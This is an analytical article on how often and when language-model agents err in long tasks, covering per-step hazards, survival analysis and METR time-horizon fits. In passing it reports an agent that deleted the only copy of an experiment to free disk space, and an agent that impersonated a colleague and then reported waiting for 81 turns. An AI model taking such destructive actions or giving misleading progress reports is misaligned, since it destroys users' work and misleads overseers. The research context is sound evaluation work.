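# Where Trained AI Agents Fail in Long Tasks: Per-Step Error Rates and Late Failures

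## What it means for an agent to fail at a particular step

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions as well as words. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program around the model, called a harness or scaffold, sends the model the instruction. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends the longer text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

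The text grows with every pass. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, and this limit, the context window, includes the model's own reply. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, so once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

A run (most papers write "trajectory") is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the end. A step is one cycle of a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returns. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) write a run as τ = (s₁, …, s_T), where each s_t is a step of this kind. The runs they collected averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest reached 200.

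Agent training commonly has two stages, as in *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026). In the first stage, imitation, Zhang and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi K3, attempt programming tasks built from real code repositories, kept only the runs whose final code passed every test, and trained their own model to reproduce those runs. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, their model attempted each task several times. An attempt scored 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm made the behaviour in the higher-scored attempts more probable. A score that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward, and it does not show which steps were good. Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for useful actions late in a run because they wanted the agent to keep making progress after hours of work. They report that it can work for more than ten hours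 and make over 1,000 tool calls on hard tasks.

### Errors and failures

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an error, which is a wrong step, from a failure, which is the outcome of a run that ends without solving its task. The distinction is worth adopting because either can occur without the other. In the paper's data, 71 percent of successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

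Rahman and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting a step as an error only if the agent commits to something rather than just looking, the choice is wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A run can still succeed after such an error, either because a later step offsets the damage or with the damage still in place. In one of their examples, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its check, so the run counts as solved.

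In about 43 percent of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure builds up gradually, with no single turning point. They leave these runs out of their analysis of first errors, whereas Zhao and colleagues assign a decisive error to every failed run. So the two teams' figures on timing describe somewhat different sets of failed runs, even where the tasks are alike.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents the distinction that engineers of dependable computer systems make between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. In work on per-step error rates, "error" usually means the wrong step itself. The engineers' definition is useful for agents because the deviation outlasts the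 step. A false belief, once written down, stays in the text that the model reads at every later step.

### One run and five moments

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5, working in a harness called Terminus2, had to build a website and save it in a git repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2, the agent issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed and printed nothing, possibly because the search found no repository and the command left the agent in the folder where it already was. The agent assumed the move had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and through step 22 it wrote the website's pages there without seeing an error message. At step 23 it tried to register the finished files with git and got an error saying that the folder was not a git repository.

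At which step did this run fail? Five moments have a claim to the title.

| Moment | What it marks | Step in this run |
|---|---|---|
| First error | The earliest wrong step, repaired later or not | 2 |
| Decisive error | The error that settles the run's failure, identified in hindsight | 2 |
| Lock-in | The step after which no successful recovery is observed | 6 |
| First visible sign | The first output that shows something is wrong | 23 |
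| End of the run | The final message, or a limit that stops the agent | 23 or later |

The table makes the concepts look more clear-cut than they are, and the first error is one example. Rahman and colleagues judge each step by what the agent knew at the time. In a terminal, no output normally means that a command worked, so an annotator following their rule might accept step 2 and mark a later step as the first error, where the agent relied on its assumption without checking it.

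The decisive error is harder still to identify, because its definition depends on a run that never took place. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally for systems of several cooperating agents. A mistake at step t of a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with everything before t unchanged, a correct action at t, and correct actions afterward. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in nearly every solvable task, because the definition assumes that every later action is correct. In practice, three expert annotators read the logs and picked the mistake they judged most severe. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels before they discussed them. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses the same definition to separate the decisive error from minor deviations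 in the same run.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test corrections experimentally. They restore the environment to its state just before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue from there five times. They then subtract the success rate the agent achieves when it repeats its original action at that step, so that the correction isn't credited for successes due to luck on a second try. This standard is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' definition because the agent can go wrong again after the correction. It also allows for more than one step where a correction would help. Canale and Soulis criticize labels because an annotator names only one decisive step, so an equally valid alternative is scored as wrong.

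Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) go further in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, arguing that you cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it by reading a finished transcript. Zhao and colleagues labelled decisive errors by reading transcripts, so their labels are careful judgements, not experimental results. Their judgement is easy to accept for the directory run, since the agent put all its later work in the folder it was in after step 2, but probably not every run is this clear.

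Lock-in also describes only what the agent did. At step 10, a person at the keyboard could presumably still have found the repository and copied the pages across. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable when they saw no recovery from it, without claiming that recovery was impossible.

The first visible sign of failure can appear before or after lock-in. Some runs print an error message while there is still time to act on it, but in others, like this one, the message appears long after the agent has stopped reconsidering. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a related term, the final failure symptom, as the step at which the bad outcome becomes observable through a wrong answer, a premature stop or an unmet requirement. This symptom may be a distant consequence of the decisive error.

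In 84.1 percent of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the last step looked correct by itself, so someone who watched only the end of the run would have had no reason to suspect a failure.

### Early or late

The directory run is an early failure if dated by its decisive error, which falls in the first tenth of a run that lasted at least 23 steps, but a late one if dated by its first error message. The decisive error typically comes before the first sign, though the gap in this run is wider than usual. Across Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the median decisive error comes at step 7, the median lock-in at step 12 and the median first sign at step 16.

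Researchers looking for the origin of the same failure can choose different steps. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace 88 failed runs from Zhang and colleagues' collection back to the earliest fault whose consequences led to the failure. The model chose the step that human experts had marked as decisive in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37, and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, this was usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the experts' step acted on. No human re-annotated the runs under the new protocol, so some of the disagreement may come from the model's mistakes.

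An error's relative position, its step number divided by the length of the run, also depends on how long the agent continues after the error. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The mistakes look very early relative to the whole run. If a time limit had stopped the agent after five turns of waiting, the same mistakes would have been much nearer the end. An agent that gives up quickly will therefore seem to err later, in relative terms, than one that continues without making progress.

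### What training might change

A trained agent completes more tasks than it did before training, or nobody would pay for the training. The higher score does not reveal which steps improved. There are three candidate answers:

1. Training lowers the per-step error rate (the share of steps at a given position that are wrong) by about the same proportion throughout the run.
2. Training mainly removes early errors, such as a misread instruction or a false assumption about the environment.
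3. The errors that remain after training move to late steps, to attempts at recovery, or to the point where the agent runs out of context, steps or time.

An agent can make fewer early errors and also have its remaining errors concentrated late in the run. These two claims need separate evidence, because late failures can become a larger share of the total without late steps getting any worse. Only a run that reaches step 80 can go wrong there, and an agent that makes fewer early mistakes gets there more often. The share of late failures also depends on which moment is counted as the failure. The directory run would count as a late failure in a tally of error messages, but as an early one in a tally of decisive errors.

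Direct measurements are scarce. To decide between the answers, we would want to compare the same agent's error rate at each step before and after training, on the same tasks. Most published studies examine agents that are already trained, so any claim about how training changed them is an inference.

Suppose a company has tested an agent only on tasks of about 30 steps and now wants to give it tasks of 300. If training lowers errors evenly across steps, improvement on the short tasks is a fair guide to improvement on the long ones. If training mainly removes early errors, a new version of the agent can score much better on the short tasks and be hardly less likely to fail at step 200. And if the remaining errors are concentrated in later steps, the short tests miss the steps where the agent is weakest. It would then make more sense to break the work into shorter runs with a check between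 them, or to stop the agent when a repair takes too long, than to wait for a better score on the same short test.

The company could not settle the matter just by sorting its old runs by length. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a run may be long because it went wrong. A fair test has to compare tasks by the number of steps they require and separately record the number the agent took.

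## How per-step error rates produce early and late failures

The simplest model of a long run gives the agent the same chance h of making an error at every step, and no way to repair one. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − h, through the first two with probability (1 − h)², and through a task of n steps with probability

P(success) = (1 − h)ⁿ

Statisticians call h the hazard, which here is the chance that a run with no errors so far makes one at a given step. An agent with a hazard of 1 percent at every step completes 74 percent of 30-step tasks and 4.9 percent of 300-step tasks. A company that tested only the short tasks would not expect so many failures on the long ones, even though the agent is no worse at step 200 than at step 2.

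### From error rate to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for length. Write p = 1 − h for the chance of getting one step right. The agent succeeds at rate s on tasks of length H when p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. The length at which the agent still succeeds half the time is 7 steps if it gets 90 percent of steps right, 69 steps at 99 percent and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. When h is small, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so this 50 percent horizon is about 0.69/h, and halving the error rate doubles it.

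Sinha and colleagues conclude, optimistically, that the length of task an agent can finish can keep doubling even when tests of single steps make progress look as if it is slowing. Improving accuracy per step from 80 to 81 percent adds about a fifth of a step to the horizon, while improving it from 99 to 99.5 percent, a gain half as large, adds 69 steps. But the horizon shrinks quickly at success rates above 50 percent. An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step can complete 69 steps at a 50 percent success rate, but only 10 at 90 percent.

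The formula is better known as an argument for pessimism about autoregressive language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yann LeCun (2023), then at Meta, argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In his slides, he called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

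The same formula supports both optimism and pessimism about long tasks. At any fixed error rate above zero, the agent's chance of success falls toward zero as the task gets longer, but for a task of any fixed length, a low enough error rate makes success likely. Whether long tasks are out of reach therefore depends on how far training can lower the error rate, and on whether the formula describes real agents at all.

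The unit also matters, because LeCun's n counts tokens and one agent step can contain hundreds of them. If every token in a 500-token step had to be right, a hazard of 1 percent per step would require an error rate of about one token in 50,000. But an agent can word a thought in many ways and still issue the right command, so most tokens don't have to be right. The formula is easier to defend for steps, because a wrong command can send the run off course.

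### The two assumptions

Sinha and colleagues make two assumptions, and say that LeCun's argument makes much the same ones. The first is that the chance of an error is constant and independent of earlier steps. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of LeCun's slide with the qualification "assuming independence of errors". The second is that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task.

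Dropping the first assumption is easy. Give each step its own hazard, h₁ for step 1, h₂ for step 2 and so on, and the formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The constant-rate formula is the special case in which all the hazards are equal. The product doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each hazard already refers only to runs that have made no error so far, but it still requires the second assumption. Explaining early and late failures requires knowing how the hazards h₁, h₂, …, hₙ vary across steps and how training changes that pattern.

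Experiments by Sinha and colleagues give reason to doubt that the per-step error rate is constant. They found that accuracy per step falls as a run goes on, partly because models make more errors once their context contains earlier ones. The effect of earlier errors cannot make the first error happen sooner, because the context contains no errors until then.

Most of LeCun's critics dispute the assumption that errors are never corrected. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a model reasoning in writing can detect and revise a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replies that the training data of a model trained only to imitate correct behaviour contains few examples of recovering from errors, and that longer texts take the model further from anything in that data.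 Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes testing it against an alternative model in which a run that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at every step.

The accuracy of the assumption depends on what counts as an error. In most of the successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent had recovered from an error. If h includes such errors, (1 − h)ⁿ is the probability of a flawless run, and the agent will succeed more often than that. Rahman and colleagues count only commitments that lead away from a solution, and they report that agents on long tasks rarely catch or reverse the first one. The formula is much closer to the truth for these errors. If we count only errors that the agent never repairs, the assumption holds by definition. But h then combines the chance of making an error with the chance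 of failing to fix it, so an agent that only got better at repairs would appear to make fewer errors.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the multiplication directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models subtasks in simulated web services, both separately and in chains of up to 20, where later subtasks could depend on earlier results. Multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicted that the models would complete 41.4 percent of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74.4 percent.

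This gap is large, but probably not all of it reflects how errors combine. The grader checked only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later work depended on, so an agent could skip some subtasks and still pass. Successful runs on these chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. The observed figure also excludes chains that no model passed, and including them lowers it to 61 percent.

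*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, sensibly describes the constant-rate formula as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that shows what the data would look like if nothing interesting were going on. This baseline's implications for the timing of failures are quite counterintuitive.

### A task of fifty steps

The first error comes at step t if the agent gets the first t − 1 steps right and step t wrong. If the hazard h is the same at every step, this happens with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1) × h.

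An agent with a 10 percent hazard at every step of a 50-step task succeeds in 0.5 percent of runs. The median first error among the failed runs is at step 7, and only 1.0 percent of all runs make their first error in steps 41–50. If training cuts the hazard to 1 percent at every step, success rises to 60.5 percent, the median first error among failed runs moves to step 22, and 6.4 percent of all runs make their first error in the last ten steps.

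Training cut the error rate at every step by a factor of ten. But someone comparing the failed runs from before and after training would see the errors move towards the end, and might well conclude that training had fixed the early steps and left a weakness in the later ones, or even created one.

Late errors increased because far more runs reached the late steps without an earlier error. Training raised the share of runs that reached step 41 without an error from 1.5 percent to 66.9 percent, a 45-fold increase. It also cut the chance that such a run would go wrong in the remaining ten steps from 65 percent to 9.6 percent, but this roughly sevenfold reduction was too small to offset the increase in runs reaching those steps.

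A different kind of training could cut the original agent's hazard from 10 percent to 0.1 percent in the first ten steps and change nothing afterwards. Success would rise only to about 1.5 percent, because the agent would still have to get through 40 steps with a hazard of 10 percent. The median first error would still move later, to step 17, and the share of runs that first go wrong in the last ten steps would nearly triple.

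| | Before training | Safer at every step | Safer in steps 1–10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in steps 1–10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hazard in steps 11–50 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Runs that succeed | 0.5% | 60.5% | 1.5% |
| Median first error among failed runs | step 7 | step 22 | step 17 |
| Share of all runs that first err in steps 41–50 | 1.0% | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Share of all runs that reach step 41 without an error | 1.5% | 66.9% | 4.2% |

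Both kinds of training move the median later and increase the share of late errors, so you can't identify which kind took place from either change. The share of late errors also doesn't always rise as the agent improves. If further training cut the hazard from 1 percent to 0.1 percent at every step, the share of all runs that first err in steps 41–50 would fall from 6.4 percent back to its original 1.0 percent, because few runs would fail at all.

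### Dividing by the runs at risk

To tell the two kinds of training apart, you have to divide the errors at each step by the number of runs that could have made one there. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, supplies the method. The estimate of the hazard at step t is

hₜ = (runs whose first error is at step t) / (runs that reach step t with no earlier error)

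The hazard is the number of first errors divided by the number of steps taken by runs still free of errors. Suppose each agent in the table attempts the 50-step task 1,000 times. Before training, we would expect about 10 first errors in steps 41–50. The runs still free of errors take only 96 steps in total there, so the hazard is 10 percent. After the even training, we would expect 64 first errors in about 6,400 such steps, a hazard of 1 percent. After the early-only training, we would expect 27 first errors in 273 steps, so the hazard is still 10 percent.

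We can then compare the agent before and after training by dividing the new hazard by the old one at each step. If training lowers errors evenly, this ratio stays about the same throughout the run (one tenth, in the example). If training mainly removes early errors, the ratio starts low and climbs towards 1. A ratio above 1 late in the run would mean that the agent had become worse there.

The hazard at a step is the chance of a first mistake there, so its denominator should leave out runs that have already gone wrong. Sinha and colleagues measure both step accuracy and task accuracy. Step accuracy counts whether the model carried out a step correctly, even if it was working from a wrong result. Task accuracy counts only the runs with no mistake up to that point. The fall in task accuracy from one step to the next gives the hazard, whereas step accuracy mixes runs with and without earlier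 mistakes. If runs with earlier mistakes produce more errors, the error rate across all runs can climb from step to step while the hazard stays flat.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to agents in episodes of up to 20 steps. The event is an agent's first "claim", an action that ends the episode, and the hazard at each step is the chance of a claim among agents that have not yet made one. The statistical model has a separate term for each step, so the hazard can vary freely from step to step. An agent that never makes a claim counts as at risk through step 20 and is then censored, meaning it leaves the data. Runs on ordinary tasks need similar treatment. A run that finishes its task at step 30 was at risk for only those 30 steps, and including it in the denominator for step 31 would make later steps look safer than they are.

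The correction is hard to apply to weak agents because they rarely reach the late steps without an error. With 100 runs instead of 1,000, the untrained agent in the example would reach step 41 error-free only once or twice, which is too few to compare with the trained agent, however many late errors the trained agent made. Researchers could run the untrained agent many more times, or start it partway through a task that has gone well so far. Sinha and colleagues did something close to the latter in an artificial arithmetic task, where they wrote an error-free history into the model's context and measured its accuracy at turn 100. This is harder in a software project, where someone has to produce 40 good steps first, and the agent may not have chosen those steps itself.

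Dividing by the runs at risk can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 1 percent at every step and the other half have 10 percent. By step 11, most runs on the hard tasks have gone wrong, so the runs still at risk come mainly from easy tasks, and their combined hazard is 3.5 percent. If training then removes every error from the first ten steps, all the hard runs reach step 11 too, and the combined hazard rises to 5.5 percent even though step 11 is no harder on any task. Evaluators therefore have to compare hazards within each task, or within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, before they attribute a rise in late errors to training.

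### What an even spread looks like

Papers on agent failures often report where in the run errors occur, but not how many runs were still at risk of failing at each point. We can still learn from these figures if we know where failures would occur for an agent that is equally reliable at every step.

With a high hazard, first errors bunch at the start because few runs reach the later steps without an error. At 10 percent in the 50-step task, 65 percent of failed runs go wrong in the first ten steps and 1 percent in the last ten. The bunching disappears as the hazard falls. At 1 percent the two shares are 24 and 16 percent, and at 0.1 percent they are 20.4 and 19.6 percent, so each fifth of the run contains close to a fifth of the first errors. The timing of first errors depends on the hazard multiplied by the number of steps. If this product is well below 1, most runs succeed and the first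 errors in the others are spread almost evenly.

As the hazard falls, the median first error moves toward the middle of the run but cannot pass it. A run that is error-free at the midpoint is as likely to go wrong in the second half as it was in the first, but fewer runs get that far, so the first half must contain at least as many first errors as the second. In the 50-step task, the median reaches step 25 at a hazard of 0.1 percent and stays there at lower hazards.

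If an agent's median first error moves from 15 percent of the way through the task to 45 percent, a smaller constant hazard would explain the change. If the median moves to 70 percent, a constant hazard cannot explain it, and the agent must be more likely to go wrong at some later steps than at earlier ones. This benchmark applies to first errors in tasks that need the same number of steps. Researchers have to measure the position of each error against the length of the task, not the length of the run.

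Training can move the median first error well past the middle of the task without making the late steps worse. Consider an agent with a hazard of 2 percent at every step of a 50-step task. It succeeds 36 percent of the time, and its median first error among failed runs is at step 19. One form of training halves the hazard at every step, while another removes all errors from the first 25 steps and leaves the hazard at 2 percent for the rest. The two trained agents succeed at nearly the same rate, 60.5 and 60.3 percent, but their median first errors are at steps 22 and 36.

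The second agent's errors all come in the second half of the run, where it is exactly as reliable as before training. The two agents complete the same share of 50-step tasks, but if their per-step error rates stay the same after step 50, the first agent does better on longer tasks. It completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks, compared with 22 percent for the second agent, and 13 percent of 200-step tasks, compared with 3 percent.

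## Whether the chance of failure falls as tasks get longer

With a constant hazard, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Researchers have checked this prediction against results published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. In 2025 the results seemed to fit it, but by February 2026 they seemed not to, because success fell more slowly than predicted. This does not necessarily mean that agents get more reliable as they work, and the evidence that they do is weak.

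### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation decides how long each one is. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the success rate to the task's length t:

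P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls around that length. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve.

A two-hour horizon measures the size of a task by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. So the human time may not be proportional to the number of steps the agent takes.

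### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, then

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

and the horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued that we should expect this if a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. His curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number per model instead of two.

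Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

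Human results did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so under a constant hazard they would have succeeded at about 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20 percent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent for the constant hazard, an arithmetic error that understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the human curve may only look different because it averages over people of different ability.

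### Hamilton's falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data in January 2026 with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when a hazard may change over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long a task the agent can manage, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes over the task. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

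Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a much lower hazard overall, but k was not clearly related to a model's capability. Hamilton reran the analysis on new METR data on 3 February and found much the same, except that GPT-5 and Claude Opus now had a scale similar to people's. He concluded that agents do not accumulate errors and get worse, and that people's hazard falls faster because they correct their errors better.

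The next day, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The change matters when using a 50 percent horizon to predict success at other task lengths. The table compares three agents with the same 50 percent horizon.

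| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given horizon, a lower k raises the success rate on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. This drawback is greatest when a job needs high reliability. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a constant hazard succeeds 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 1 minute 45 seconds. With k = 0.6, it reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about six seconds.

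According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated the model's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes. A Weibull curve with that gap has a k of about 0.48. Ord therefore expected the model's k to be closer to the human value than other agents' are, and he was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of it was ordinary.

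The change in data may explain part of this. The Decoder's figures predate the larger set of tasks that METR released in January 2026. A later fit to that set gives the model a 50 percent horizon of 294 minutes, and the slope of the fit implies an 80 percent horizon of about 52 minutes. The ratio between these horizons matches a Weibull curve with k near 0.65, which is unremarkable for an AI agent. Ord suspected there was too little data on any one model.

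### Easy tasks and hard tasks

METR's scores show whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. Hamilton and Ord inferred what happens during a run by comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks.

Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a constant hazard of 20 percent per step, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 1 percent. The agent completes 51 percent of 10-step tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, that rate would imply 26 percent success on 20-step tasks, but the agent completes 41 percent of them, nearly all easy ones. A Weibull curve through the two success rates has a k of 0.37, which happens to be Hamilton's figure for people.

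The hazard of the combined runs falls from 10.5 percent at step 1 to 3.4 percent at step 10 because runs on hard tasks fail first, as in the earlier example of mixed tasks.

Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, warning that averaging tasks with different constant hazards would produce a hazard that appeared to fall. He doesn't return to it in his February post, although METR's data contain strong signs of this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on each of these tasks, it would succeed in all six runs on fewer than 2 percent of them.

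Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same thing across 26 models and 228 tasks. When a model ran the same task repeatedly, it passed every run or failed every run in 83 percent of cases. If task length alone determined a model's chance of success, that figure should have been about 60 percent.

They also found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. METR's 30-minute tasks probably happen to be about as hard for AI models as its 2-minute ones. If the result instead reflected the hazard within a run, agents would almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth, and then start failing again, which is much less plausible.

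Errors in the task lengths can also make a hazard appear to fall. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates the length, and 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks listed as two hours long therefore take half an hour. Such errors make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers k.

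A few failures on very short tasks can similarly have a large effect on the shape of the curve, even at lengths of many hours. In the same note, METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper.

### Two runs of the same task

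Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if METR's β is 1 or less, a curve of this kind can't establish how the hazard changes within a task. A set of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a set of tasks on which the hazard rises as the agent works, provided the tasks vary enough in difficulty. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, and the Weibull fit still gave a k of 0.53, below Hamilton's range for the strongest models.

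METR's repeated runs can help test whether an agent's hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the hazard falls during a task, the two short runs carry more risk because the agent has to get through the riskier first hour twice. If the hazard rises, they carry less risk because the agent never reaches the riskier second hour.

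Ruiqi Zhao therefore measures how often two runs of the same task both succeed, then finds how much longer a task must be for a single run to succeed that often. If it must be twice as long, the hazard is constant on average. A higher ratio suggests a falling hazard, and a lower ratio suggests a rising one.

None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard for any model. For the two models in the data released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the matching task was about 1.45 times as long, with 95 percent intervals from about 1.2 to 1.9. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

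The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, though. Runs launched together may share a technical problem that makes them succeed or fail together, which would bias the result towards a rising hazard. When the analysis used only pairs of runs from different batches, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 widened to include 2. In the basic analysis, nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data had intervals entirely below 2, but none did when only tasks with measured human times were included.

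The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot confirm the second assumption. If longer tasks are harder per minute, they will look like tasks with a rising hazard. The paper's only author says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, but the central formula is short enough to check by hand, so the assumptions are a greater concern than the mathematics.

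A k below 1 in METR's data is not good evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The repeated runs are weak evidence of the opposite.

### Too few long tasks

For the strongest models, there is also little data on the tasks where a falling hazard would matter most. On tasks ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant hazard succeeds one time in a thousand, while an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds one time in sixteen. METR can observe this difference for a model with a horizon of a few minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, METR would need 120-hour tasks, and its suite contained none longer than 30 hours.

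The long tasks in METR's suite are not well measured. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

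The data also can't settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's log-logistic curve for another seven. METR tested both curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and they predicted the results about equally well. Yet Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve.

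In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should help with the shortage of long tasks, but the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and Ruiqi Zhao's results changed with the source of the human times.

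### Do newer models improve evenly?

Hamilton finds that newer models have a lower hazard but a similar k, which is more direct evidence about the effect of training. If k is unchanged, the hazard on a Weibull curve falls by the same proportion at every length, as we would expect if training removed errors evenly.

METR's tests give some support to the idea that the shape stays the same. METR compared fits that gave each model its own slope β with a fit in which all models shared one, and the shared slope best predicted the held-out results. In METR's original data, the two horizons also grew at similar rates, with the 50 percent horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213.

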